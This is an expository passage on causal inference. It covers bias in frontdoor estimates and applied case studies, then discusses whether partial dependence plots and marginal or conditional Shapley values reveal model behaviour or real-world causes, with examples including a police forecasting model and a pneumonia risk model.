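Thoemmes and Kim (2023), in *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models*, worked out what happens to the frontdoor estimate when each condition is false. In a linear model, this estimate is the coefficient of X in a regression of M on X, multiplied by the coefficient of M in a regression of Y on both M and X. In their running example, with standardised variables, X affects M with strength 0.3, M affects Y with strength 0.3, and the unmeasured confounder adds 0.25 to the correlation between X and Y. The frontdoor estimate equals the true effect, 0.09, while a regression of Y on X alone gives 0.34.

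If X also affects Y directly, bypassing M, the frontdoor estimate leaves out this direct effect. The estimate is then too low if the direct effect is positive and too high if it is negative. With a direct effect of 0.2, the true total effect would be 0.29, but the estimate would still be 0.09. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, found a similar underestimate in a simulation with two parallel mediators. The true effect was 0.5, and leaving out one mediator gave an estimate of 0.246. Such an estimate is still usable for the effect that passes through the measured mediator. If the two mediators instead follow one another in a single chain, measuring either is enough.

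If an unmeasured variable affects both M and Y, the sign of the error is also predictable. Let α be the effect of X on M and δ the association that this variable adds between M and Y. The estimate is off by αδ / (1 − α²), so it is too high when X raises M and the variable moves M and Y in the same direction. With α = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is about 0.156 instead of 0.09. The error is much larger when X largely determines M, because the denominator is then small. Each unit of δ adds about a third of a unit to the error when α is 0.3, but more than two units when α is 0.8.

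An unmeasured common cause of X and M is harder to reason about because it biases both regressions, often in opposite directions. It inflates the apparent effect of X on M. X also becomes a collider between this common cause and the original confounder, so conditioning on X in the second regression opens a path between them. In the running example, if the common cause adds 0.2 to the correlation between X and M, Thoemmes and Kim's formula implies an error of about +0.027. Doubling the original confounding from 0.25 to 0.5 changes the error to about −0.007. An analyst who doesn't know the size of the confounding therefore can't tell the direction of the error. A different formula would not solve this, because Pearl showed that the effect is not identifiable if an unmeasured variable affects both X and one of its children on a path to Y.

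A frontdoor estimate can be less accurate than a naive one when its assumptions are violated. Thoemmes and Kim compared the two over a grid of parameter values from −0.9 to 0.9. With every kind of violation allowed, the frontdoor estimate was at least as accurate in only 27% of cases. This rose to 67% when they ruled out a direct effect of X on Y, and to 90% when they also ruled out confounding between M and Y. Real studies are not spread evenly over such a grid, so these percentages are not odds for any particular study, but they suggest that the assumption of no direct effect deserves the most scrutiny. Bellemare and colleagues simulated cases where the original confounder also affects the mediator. The frontdoor estimate was better than the naive one when that link was weak and worse when it was strong, with the crossover at a coefficient of about 1, twice the confounder's coefficient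 for X or for Y.

Poor measurement biases the estimate even when the graph is right. If the recorded value of M has a correlation of 0.8 with its true value, the estimate in the running example falls from 0.09 to about 0.056. Errors in recording X also cause bias, because conditioning on a noisy version of X only partly blocks the backdoor path from M to Y.

### Which pairings must occur

The inner sum uses P(y | m, x') for every combination of m and x', so positivity here requires every mediator value to occur with every treatment value. The data must include smokers without tar and nonsmokers with it. The invented study has 20,000 of each, and the result depends heavily on them. If every smoker had tar and no nonsmoker did, tar would not vary among people with the same smoking habit, leaving no way to estimate its effect among them.

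M has to vary for reasons other than X, and those reasons must not affect Y in any other way. A source of variation that meets the first condition can fail the second. For example, air pollution could explain why some nonsmokers have tar in their lungs, but it may also cause cancer by other routes. A mediator that X completely determines can't be used for this purpose. This is a problem for mediators inside a neural network, where the input determines the value of every unit.

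Sometimes only one pairing is missing. Suppose X is signing up for a training course and M is attending it, and nobody can attend without signing up. The average effect on the whole population is then out of reach, but the average effect on those who signed up is not. Glynn and Kashin, in *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, show that in this case the frontdoor estimate reduces to

P(M = 1 | X = 1) × (E[Y | X = 1, M = 1] − E[Y | X = 1, M = 0])

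The frontdoor estimate is the share of people who attended among those who signed up, multiplied by the difference in outcomes between them and the people who signed up but didn't attend. It uses no data on people who never signed up. In *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), Glynn and Kashin point out that this is useful when researchers cannot withhold a treatment from anyone, perhaps for ethical reasons.

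### Observed covariates and newer estimators

The three conditions are stricter than they need to be, because an analyst can also block unwanted paths by conditioning on measured variables. Suppose dust in some workplaces affects whether people smoke, how much tar is in their lungs and whether they get cancer. Workplace then confounds both the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer. If the study recorded workplace, we can apply the frontdoor formula within each type of workplace and average the results.

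*Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) calls the general version the conditional frontdoor criterion. For observed covariates W that X does not affect, M must still intercept every directed path from X to Y. But now W only has to block the backdoor paths from X to M, and X and W together have to block those from M to Y. The formula becomes

P(y | do(x)) = Σw P(w) Σm P(m | x, w) Σx' P(y | m, x', w) P(x' | w)

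Bellemare and colleagues checked this in a simulation with one observed confounder of X, the mediator and Y, and one unmeasured confounder of X and Y. The frontdoor estimate that controlled for the observed confounder was 0.251, the same as the estimate from a regression that also controlled for the unmeasured confounder. A regression that included neither the mediator nor the unmeasured confounder gave 0.452.

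In a large graph it may not be obvious which mediators to use. Pearl's definition lets an analyst check a proposed set but gives no way of finding one. *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets* (Jeong, 2022) addresses that problem. One of its example graphs has four valid sets, {A}, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, so a researcher who can't measure B or C can still use A.

The formula can also be hard to estimate because it contains P(m | x), which is hard to model when the mediator M is continuous or consists of many variables. *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (Guo, Benkeser and Nabi, 2023) develops estimators that work with machine-learning methods, and some of these estimators avoid modelling the mediator's distribution. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025) adapts methods from backdoor adjustment to estimate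 how the effect varies with a person's observed characteristics. Its estimators use fitted models for several parts of the formula. The resulting bias depends on products of those models' errors, so moderate errors in each model can still leave a small error in the result.

The frontdoor conditions must still be true. If a study measures only X, M and Y, any table of results with no empty cells is compatible with the frontdoor graph, so the data cannot refute it. Guo and colleagues offer tests for an extended version of the model. These tests use Verma constraints, which are independences that a graph implies for the distribution after an intervention but not for the raw data.

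### The search for a convincing example

Researchers have rarely used the frontdoor criterion. Glynn and Kashin attribute this to a concern, which several statisticians raised as early as 1995, that its assumptions will seldom hold. Bellemare and colleagues, citing Imbens, report two objections even to the smoking example. Smoking may cause cancer in ways that don't involve tar, and a hazardous workplace may cause both tar deposits and cancer. The conditional criterion could adjust for workplace hazards if someone recorded them, but it could not deal with smoking's direct effect on cancer.

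Glynn and Kashin tested the frontdoor method on a job training programme in the United States whose effect had already been measured in a randomised experiment. Among the men who signed up, 42.7% never enrolled. The frontdoor estimate compares the later earnings of these men with the earnings of those who did enrol. They expected the estimate to be too high, because men who enrol are probably more diligent. It was only slightly too high, and it fell within the experiment's 95% confidence interval. For men who were or had been married, it was also closer to the experimental result than ordinary covariate adjustment was, with every set of covariates they tried.

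Their study of early voting in Florida went much worse. The treatment was the availability of early voting in 2008, the mediator was using it, and the outcome was turnout. Glynn and Kashin called the plain frontdoor estimates "implausibly large". Everyone who votes early has voted, and many of them would have voted on election day anyway, while the comparison group includes people who didn't vote at all. To correct for this, Glynn and Kashin subtracted the apparent effect in a group whose turnout early voting should hardly have changed, such as people who had previously voted by absentee ballot, which left a small positive effect. The correction also assumes that the bias is the same in both groups after adjusting for their different rates of early voting.

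Bellemare and colleagues argue that the conditions do hold in their study of 95.6 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Passengers could authorise the app to match them with another passenger in return for a lower fare, and it found a match for 70% of those who did. Here X is authorising a shared ride, M is sharing one, and Y is whether the passenger tips. Thrifty people are more likely to authorise sharing and less likely to tip, and the data don't record thrift. But whether the app finds a match depends on who else wants a similar trip at that moment. The analysis controls for the fare and for each combination of route and two-hour time slot.

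With the same controls, a naive regression found that authorising a shared ride lowered the chance of a tip by 6.3 percentage points, while the frontdoor estimate was 0.8 points. The paper attributes most of the difference to the kind of passenger who chooses the cheaper service, and very little to the choice itself. The frontdoor estimate applies only to passengers who authorised sharing, since nobody who refused was matched.

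Random matching makes the link from sharing to tipping credible, but the assumption that authorising has no direct effect on tipping is more open to question. As in the smoking table, the naive difference has two parts, with 0.8 points passing through actual sharing and 5.5 points remaining when sharing is held fixed. The paper attributes all of the 5.5 points to the type of passenger. If choosing the budget option itself makes people feel less obliged to tip, even when they ride alone, some of the 5.5 points are an effect of authorising, and the frontdoor estimate is too small. Controlling for the fare removes one such direct effect but not all of them.

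Defenders' other candidates have a similar structure. Someone chooses or has X for reasons nobody can measure, and then a partly random process determines M. A criminal record may affect employment through a background check that sometimes makes mistakes, and a fetal anomaly may affect medical decisions through an ultrasound scan that sometimes misses it or reports one that isn't there. Because these tests err in both directions, every combination of X and M occurs. The main worry is again a direct path from X to the outcome that bypasses M. For example, an applicant may disclose a conviction, or an employer may notice a gap in employment, whatever the background check finds.

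An exercise in *The Effects of Interventions* describes a setting where the frontdoor conditions are easier to believe because they follow from how a drug is sold and how it works. A pharmacy sells the drug in fresh bottles for $10 and in three-year-old bottles for $1. The active ingredient has broken down in 95% of the old bottles and 5% of the fresh ones, yet buyers of the old bottles recover more often. Customers chose by price and age and did not know what was in their particular bottle, so whatever influenced their choice could affect the contents they got only through that choice. The drug also works only through its contents. A customer who accepts both assumptions can use the pharmacy's records to justify buying the fresh bottle.

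## If a model's inputs can be set directly, what is there to adjust for?

Doctors and economists need the two criteria because they often can't run the experiment they want. With a trained model, anyone with access can change one input, keep the others as they are, and see exactly how the output changes for that case. But people usually want to know how a model responds to an input in general, or how far that input moved a prediction from the average. That requires choosing values for all the other inputs, and the backdoor criterion is relevant to that choice.

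### Real-world features and model inputs

Suppose the police now train a model on both temperature and ice cream sales, and it computes

Ŷ = temperature/20 + sales/80

Like the earlier model, it forecasts 5 crimes for a cool day (50 degrees, about 200 sales) and 9 for a hot one (90 degrees, about 360 sales). If an officer changes the temperature in a cool day's record to 90, the sales figure stays at 200 because the weather hasn't changed, and the forecast becomes 4.5 + 2.5 = 7. If the day had actually warmed to 90 degrees, people would have bought more ice cream, and the forecast would have been 9.

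Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, base their argument on this difference between a real-world feature and a model input. Their graph represents each feature with two variables, the object's actual property X̃_j and the value X_j that goes into the model. The two are normally equal, and the arrows run X̃_j → X_j → Ŷ. The real-world features may affect one another or share causes in any pattern, but no input affects another input. Setting X_j removes the arrow from X̃_j and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged.

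Now let X_T be the inputs we set, treated as one variable, and X_rest the others. A backdoor path from X_T to the output has to run back into the real world and return through another input, as in

X_1 ← X̃_1 → X̃_2 → X_2 → Ŷ

X_rest blocks every such path, because the returning input is the middle of a chain. X_rest also contains no descendant of X_T. It therefore satisfies the backdoor criterion, and the adjustment formula gives

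E[Ŷ | do(X_T = x_T)] = Σ E[Ŷ | x_T, x_rest] P(x_rest) = Σ f(x_T, x_rest) P(x_rest) = E[f(x_T, X_rest)]

where the sums run over the values of X_rest. The middle step holds because the model computes its output from its inputs without any noise.

The adjustment is for the other inputs, X_rest, which are associated with the chosen inputs, X_T, in the real world. Adjusting for them means running the model with X_T fixed at x_T and averaging its output over the usual distribution of X_rest. Janzing and colleagues call the result the marginal expectation. The remaining inputs keep their associations with one another and lose only their association with X_T. The conditional expectation, E[f(X) | X_T = x_T], instead averages over the values that X_rest has in cases where X_T equals x_T.

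The police model's average forecast is 7. Setting the temperature input to 90 gives a marginal expectation of 4.5 + 3.5 = 8, because the sales term averages 3.5 over all days. The conditional expectation is 9, because every 90-degree day has high sales.

According to Janzing and colleagues, the only causal knowledge this calculation requires is that the model's inputs cause its output, so it needs no graph of the world. The answer is the same whether heat causes ice cream sales or the reverse, and even if a feature is a consequence of the outcome. Imbens's objection that nobody can defend a missing arrow does not apply here, because the absence of arrows between inputs is a fact about a computer program.

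Positivity is not an obstacle either. The analyst can run the model on input combinations that never occur in the data, so the formula always returns a number.

### Partial dependence plots

The partial dependence plot draws the marginal expectation for one input as a curve. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, give the usual estimate from n rows of data:

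PD_j(x) = (1/n) Σ f(x, the other inputs of row i)

To find the height of the curve for age 40, for example, the analyst changes everyone's age to 40, leaves the rest of each record alone, runs the model on all the records and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other ages gives the whole curve. (Whether the curve also describes the world is a separate question, which does need a graph of the world.)

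If the model adds a function of X_j to a function of the other inputs, the plot recovers the function of X_j up to an additive constant. If the model multiplies them, the plot recovers the function of X_j up to a constant factor. But averaging can hide an input's effect. If f(x1, x2) = x1x2 and X2 is equally often +1 and −1, the plot for X1 is flat at zero, although changing x1 changes the output in every case.

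### An average causal effect for neural networks

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, use the same marginal expectation to explain neural networks. They treat the network as a structural causal model in which each neuron is a function of the neurons in the layer below. Substituting these functions into one another eliminates the hidden layers, leaving only arrows from the inputs to the outputs. They then define the average causal effect of setting input i to α as

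ACE = E[Ŷ | do(X_i = α)] − baseline_i

The baseline is the average of E[Ŷ | do(X_i = α)] over all values of α between the input's minimum and maximum, with each value equally likely. In effect, the method shifts a partial dependence curve so that its average height is zero. An input whose curve is flat therefore has no effect at any value. For temperature in the police model, the baseline is 7, the height of the curve at 70 degrees, so the effect of 90 degrees is +1.

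Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose equal weights because they assumed no knowledge of how someone would intervene. An analyst with such knowledge can use other weights or a single reference value, and this choice affects the result. If nine days in ten were cool, the baseline for temperature would be 6.2, but the average forecast would be 5.4. The inputs' effects therefore may not add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and the method doesn't require them to.

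Calculating the expectation directly means running the network on every row of data for every α. To avoid this, the method uses a second-order Taylor approximation around the inputs' means:

E[f(X) | do(X_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ_j Σ_k f_jk(μ) Cov(X_j, X_k)

Here μ contains α for input i and the mean of every other input, and f_jk is the second derivative of f with respect to inputs j and k. The first-order terms vanish because deviations from a mean average to zero. The means and covariances come from the training data, except that every covariance involving X_i is set to zero because the intervention makes X_i a constant. For f(x1, x2) = x1x2, leaving those covariances in would add Cov(X1, X2) to the answer and count a real-world association as an effect of the input.

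With many inputs, even the second derivatives take a lot of computation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only a few runs of the network. On a network trained to read handwritten digits, it cut the time per calculation from 3.04 seconds to 0.04. They then fit a polynomial to the results for several values of α, so that later queries need no further runs. The approximation assumes a smooth network. In a network built only from piecewise linear units, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the method reduces to running the network once with every other input at its mean.

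The method also assumes that inputs do not cause one another, though they may share causes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues present this as an assumption about the data, and defend it for images by arguing that someone can paint over one pixel without changing its neighbours. If we separate inputs from real-world features, as Janzing and colleagues do, an ordinary feedforward network meets the assumption automatically. For example, changing the number in the temperature field doesn't change the number in the ice cream sales field, even though heat affects sales in the real world.

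Recurrent networks, which process sequences, are an exception when the output at one step becomes an input at the next, because changing an early input then changes later ones within the program. For these networks, the method runs the network on each training sequence with the early input set to α and estimates the means and covariances from the resulting sequences.

One of the paper's experiments shows why it helps to test what a network does rather than assume it. The first three values of each simulated sequence determined its label, and a network learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. The third value had an average causal effect of zero, even though it helped determine the label. Replacing it with noise in a million sequences changed none of the predictions. The first three values always indicated the same label, so the network had learned to classify sequences without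 using the third. Integrated Gradients, a widely used method based on derivatives, nevertheless gave the third value a positive score.

### Shapley values and the unused input

While a partial dependence plot summarises a model's behaviour over many cases, a Shapley value concerns one prediction. For a model with n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

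The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S have their actual values. The result equals the average change in the expected output when input i is revealed, taken over all orders in which the inputs can be revealed one at a time. With two inputs, it is half the change when i is revealed first plus half the change when i is revealed second. The results for all the inputs add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

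*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) lists the axioms that only this way of dividing the total satisfies. Symmetry requires equal shares for players who contribute equally to every set, and the dummy axiom requires a share of zero for a player who never contributes. Additivity requires that when two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

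None of this determines v(S), because the absent inputs still need values. Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP defined v(S) as the conditional expectation but approximated it with the marginal expectation, because the conditional expectation is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, and that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately were making it worse.

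Their example is a model with two inputs that ignores the second, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the data, the two inputs always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Inputs with known values | v(S), conditional | v(S), marginal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X1 | x1 | x1 |
| X2 | x2, which equals x1 | 1/2 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

The Shapley value of the unused input X2 is then:

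Conditional: φ_2 = ½(x1 − ½) + ½(x1 − x1) = x1/2 − 1/4

Marginal: φ_2 = ½(½ − ½) + ½(x1 − x1) = 0

If both inputs equal 1, conditional averaging gives each of them +1/4, while marginal averaging gives X1 the whole +1/2. The conditional result still satisfies the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to v, not f. Learning X2 changes the conditional expectation because it reveals X1.

This also happens when the inputs are correlated but not identical. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, considers a linear model with two standardised inputs whose correlation is ρ. If the model ignores X1 and multiplies X2 by β, conditional averaging still assigns ρβx1/2 to X1. When ρ is 0.8, X1 gets 40% of what it would get if its coefficient were β and the inputs were independent.

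Janzing and colleagues also compared the two approaches on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone recordings of people's movements. They took α_j(x_j − E[X_j]) as the true contribution of an input with coefficient α_j, and marginal averaging came much closer to it. But in a linear model that expression is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so the comparison assumes that marginal averaging is correct and isn't independent evidence for it.

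### Inputs that never occur

To get its answer of 8 for a 90-degree day, marginal averaging runs the police model on 90-degree days with only 200 ice cream sales, a combination the city has never had. It can also produce impossible combinations. In Rozenfeld's example, a model takes age and possession of a driving licence as inputs, and marginal averaging can produce licensed drivers under 16. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a model has inputs X1, X2 and X3, where X3 is always the product of the other two, so averaging over X3 while holding X1 and X2 fixed almost always breaks that rule. The training data contain no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet they affect the explanation.

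Three versions of the police model show what is at stake. All give 5 for every cool day and 9 for every hot one. The table shows the Shapley values for a hot day:

| Model | Marginal: temperature | Marginal: sales | Conditional: temperature | Conditional: sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| temperature/10 | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| temperature/20 + sales/80 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| sales/40 | 0 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

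No one can tell these models apart using the city's records, so which one the police get may depend on details of the training method. Kumar and colleagues consider the differences between them irrelevant to explaining a prediction for a real day. But the differences matter when the usual association breaks down. If the city closed the ice cream shops on a 90-degree day, the models would forecast 9, 4.5 and 0. Marginal averaging reveals this difference in advance, while conditional averaging gives all three models the same explanation.

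How much the unnatural inputs distort an explanation depends on the kind of model. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) notes that the output of a tree ensemble, which combines many decision trees, stays within the range of values it learned from real data. The paper argues that the ensemble's partial dependence curves therefore keep roughly the right scale, but it did not test this by comparing curves on and off the data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, advises against partial dependence plots when inputs are highly correlated.

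The problem is more serious when the person who built the model wants to mislead. Using car insurance and criminal justice data, Xin and colleagues showed that a model can have neutral-looking partial dependence plots while discriminating in nearly all its predictions for real people. A regulator who sees only the plot can't detect this, because the plot depends partly on the model's outputs for people who don't exist.

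### The case for conditional averaging

Conditional averaging avoids unnatural inputs by filling in the missing values from similar real cases. For example, *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) approximates the conditional distribution using the records most similar to the case being explained on the known inputs.

Supporters of conditional averaging also see an advantage in giving credit to an unused input. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's neighbourhood but not their race, and the two are closely related. Marginal averaging gives race a value of zero, while conditional averaging gives it a value that reflects how well race predicts the model's decisions. An auditor could use that value to spot that neighbourhood is acting as a proxy for race.

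Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, illustrates this with the model f = 2x1 + x3 and an input X2 that the model doesn't use but that has a correlation of 0.8 with X1. Importance here means how much an input helps in guessing the model's output across the whole data set. With marginal averaging, X1 scores 4 and X2 scores 0. With conditional averaging, they score 2.72 and 1.28. The total is 4 either way, but conditional averaging gives about a third of it to X2 because someone who knows X2 can guess much of X1.

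But conditional averages are hard to estimate. With d inputs there are 2^d sets S, each with its own conditional distribution, and errors in estimating those distributions carry over into the explanation. Highly correlated inputs are especially difficult. In Gnasso's simulations with a correlation of 0.9, 95% confidence intervals for the two correlated inputs contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time. Gnasso compares this to weak overlap in causal inference. The shortage of data that makes marginal averaging extrapolate therefore also affects conditional averaging.

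The results also depend on which redundant variables the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one input can change the scores of all the others, even when the model's predictions stay the same. For example, suppose f = AB, where A and B are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both equal 1, each gets a score of 3/8. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, A's score rises to 5/12, and B and C get 1/6 each. Two auditors could therefore give different figures for a sensitive feature only because one listed a duplicate.

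### The reply, and the position in 2026

Rozenfeld replies to the objection about unnatural inputs that extrapolation is a practical problem, which better data or better-behaved models can reduce, whereas conditional averaging is wrong in principle. If we set X1 and then draw X2 from its distribution given X1, we are acting as if X1 caused X2. If we set X2 and draw X1, we are acting as if X2 caused X1. With two inputs, the conditional Shapley value is exactly the average of the causal Shapley values under these two assumptions, where causal Shapley values are ones that take into account a causal graph of the real features. Both assumptions may be false, since a third variable may cause the correlation.

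This is a good argument against anyone who reads a conditional attribution as the effect of an intervention. It is weaker against Gnasso, who states that the conditional measure is not causal and shows only which features carry information about the prediction. Gnasso's claim that it also measures the model's use of features is harder to accept, because X2 scores 1.28 in a model that does not use X2.

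One compromise is to keep the intervention but discard implausible combinations of inputs. *RelShap* (2026) describes a version in which a separate classifier judges whether each combination looks like real data, so the explanation depends on how good that classifier is. Filtering can also defeat the purpose of the intervention. Plausibility depends on all the inputs at once, so it is a collider, and selecting on it makes the inputs dependent again. In the police model, keeping only plausible 90-degree days leaves only days with high sales, and the answer goes back from 8 to 9.

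By 2026 marginal averaging had become the usual choice in software. Gnasso reports that recent versions of TreeSHAP, the standard implementation for tree models, use it by default, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls it the common version of SHAP. Researchers still disagree about the choice, which Gnasso calls "not a settled matter". Sarpong and Commey treat marginal and conditional averaging as answers to different questions, and agree with the advice that every paper should say which one it computes.

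The argument of Janzing and colleagues seems right for explaining what a model does with its inputs. The objection from unnatural inputs doesn't refute it, but it does mean the explanation may include behaviour nobody will ever encounter, so an analyst should check how many of the averaged cases are realistic. The result also describes only the model. Flaxman and colleagues point out that the link between marginal SHAP and the do-operator relies on a flat graph with no arrows between features, which is generally not the graph of the process that produced the data.

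The choice may matter less to the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. No version reliably made their decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation. Conditional averaging raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while marginal averaging had no clear effect on confidence.

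## When does a model's response to a feature reveal a cause in the world?

People often read a partial dependence curve as a forecast of what would happen if they changed the real feature. Zhao and Hastie pointed out that this reading is correct if the model's output f(x, x_rest) equals E[Y | x, x_rest] and the other features form a valid adjustment set for X. The curve averages the model's output over the marginal distribution of the other features, and backdoor adjustment averages E[Y | x, x_rest] in the same way, so under these conditions the curve gives E[Y | do(X = x)].

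Zhao (2024) writes in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* that the analyst must also assume positivity, and that confounding is automatically absent only for the model's own output.

### What a causal reading requires

Zhao and Hastie list three requirements:

- a model that predicts well, so that f is close to the real relationship;
- enough knowledge of the causal graph to justify the backdoor condition;
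- a way to display the model's response, such as a partial dependence plot.

Good predictions alone do not guarantee the right f. The police model from the previous section, temperature/20 + sales/80, forecasts crime accurately, and temperature is a valid adjustment set for the effect of ice cream sales. Sales have no effect on crime, yet the model's partial dependence curve for sales rises from 6 crimes at 200 sales to 8 at 360. The true average number of crimes is temperature/10, and the model differs from it only for combinations of temperature and sales that have never occurred in the city.

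Training methods can make such errors more likely. Dillon and colleagues simulated a subscription business in which advertising had no effect on renewal. The model's inputs included both confounders, monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, but SHAP still showed advertising raising the predicted chance of renewal. The training method favours simple models, and advertising spending summarised both confounders in one number. Dillon and colleagues then used double machine learning, which trains one model to predict advertising from the other features and another to predict renewal from them, then tests whether the unexplained part of advertising predicts the unexplained part of renewal. They found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85).

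Double machine learning could not correct the estimate for discounts because sales staff gave bigger discounts to customers who needed the product less, and nobody had measured need. Discounts slightly increased renewal in the simulation, but both SHAP and double machine learning showed them reducing it. The analyst would have needed knowledge of the business to realize that a confounder was missing.

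The graph also matters when every variable is measured. In *PDP and Causal Interpretation*, Dassen simulated data from five small graphs, trained random forests (models that average many decision trees) on the data, and compared their partial dependence curves with the results of simulated interventions. When Z confounded X and Y and the model had both X and Z as inputs, the curves were close to the truth except at extreme values of X. When Z was a mediator (X → Z → Y), the curves were much too flat, and in four of the nine settings they sloped the wrong way.

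A partial dependence curve can be flat because opposite responses cancel. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot avoids this by drawing a separate curve for each row of data, but it still needs the causal assumptions. Zhao and Hastie note that an ICE curve does not give the expected real outcome of changing X if X affects any other feature.

### Air pollution and house prices in Boston

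Zhao and Hastie tried a causal interpretation of a model fitted to data on 506 areas around Boston. Economists had assembled the data in the 1970s to estimate how much people would pay for clean air. The outcome is the median house price, and the feature of interest is the concentration of nitrogen oxides, in parts per 10 million. The other features include crime, the number of rooms, the age of the houses, the distance to employment centres and the percentage of lower-class residents.

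The partial dependence curves from a random forest, a gradient boosting machine and a Bayesian model called BART suggested that house prices hardly respond to pollution until it reaches about 0.67, and then drop. BART's curve had an odd shape between 0.6 and 0.7. In the random forest's ICE plot, the curves for individual areas all fell sharply near 0.67 and had similar shapes, so the response did not seem to depend much on an area's other features. The original economic analysis had instead assumed that a house's value to buyers changes smoothly with air quality.

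We can call this drop an effect of pollution only if we assume that pollution affects none of the other features and that those features block every backdoor path. Zhao and Hastie find the first assumption quite reasonable, because pollution probably results from things like industry and roads. But they say in a footnote that all such assumptions in their examples rest on their "subjective judgment", and they leave open whether confounding explains the drop.

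The backdoor criterion may not hold. It fails if pollution drives away people who can afford to move, because the percentage of lower-class residents is then a descendant of pollution. It also fails if cheap housing attracts poorer residents, because that percentage is then a descendant of the outcome. The agreement between the models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are built from decision trees, whose predictions change in steps.

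The order of events can make the assumptions easier to defend. Zhao and Hastie also analysed 39,797 news articles, with the number of social media shares as the outcome. Publishers usually settle an article's title late, so the title is unlikely to have affected the article's other features. Articles with strongly positive or negative titles got up to 30% more shares, but the effect estimated from the partial dependence curve was no more than 10%. An unmeasured confounder could still account for some of that 10%. Zhao and Hastie recommend using partial dependence plots to suggest causal hypotheses, then testing them with an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

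### The model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit the others to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a system that learned readable rules from the data produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

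The pattern was real. According to the Microsoft researcher Rich Caruana (2017), people with asthma tend to seek care sooner, and doctors treated them as very high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This treatment reduced their death rate. The researchers judged the neural networks unsafe to use on patients and chose logistic regression, a simpler method.

Treatment here is a mediator, not a confounder, because asthma leads to intensive treatment, which improves survival. The lower risk may therefore be a correct total effect of asthma as long as the hospital keeps treating asthma patients this way. But a doctor deciding whom to send home needs to know patients' risk without hospital treatment, which asthma may raise a great deal. Using the model for this decision would take away the treatment that made asthma look safe. Testing the model on more of the hospital's past patients would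 not reveal the problem, because they received the same treatment.

Like asthma, chest pain and heart disease looked protective, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract. The rule-based system had not produced rules about them, so the researchers noticed the pattern only years later, when they used a more readable kind of model. They believe the neural network from the 1990s had learned it too.

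### Can a nonzero response identify a direct cause?

Measuring the size of an effect is ambitious. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask only whether a model's response can show which features are direct causes of the outcome. For a feature with values 0 and 1, they define the average response as

E[f(1, X_rest) − f(0, X_rest)]

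which is the difference between two points on the partial dependence curve. Their main theorem states that this number is nonzero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of Y, provided that:

- the data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that variables are independent only where the graph implies it;
- the model reproduces P(Y | X) exactly;
- no feature is a descendant of Y;
- there are no unobserved variables.

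The theorem is attractive because the analyst only has to know that the features come before the outcome, and doesn't have to draw the graph. For example, a biologist may know that gene activity affects the amount of a protein without knowing how the genes affect one another.

One half of the theorem follows from the blocking rule. Once we know all the direct causes of Y, no other feature that comes before Y gives any more information about Y. Changing one of these other features while holding the rest fixed therefore never changes the model's output, so a feature with a nonzero average response must be a direct cause. The method can't find indirect causes, because their response is zero.

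Unobserved variables complicate this. Suppose an infection raises the risk of death but nobody has tested for it, and the model has fever as an input. Fever then acts as a proxy for the infection and gets a nonzero response, which Cheng and colleagues accept as a reasonable substitute. They also accept an observed cause of the hidden variable. But three kinds of feature can get a nonzero response without being a direct cause or an acceptable substitute:

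- **A cause of the proxy.** A recent vaccination against some other disease can cause fever. Fever is a collider between the vaccination and the infection, so among patients with fever, the vaccinated are less likely to be infected. The model then associates vaccination with a lower risk of death.
- **A feature that shares a hidden cause with the proxy.** If nobody recorded the vaccination but the data include sore arms, a sore arm gets a nonzero response for the same reason.
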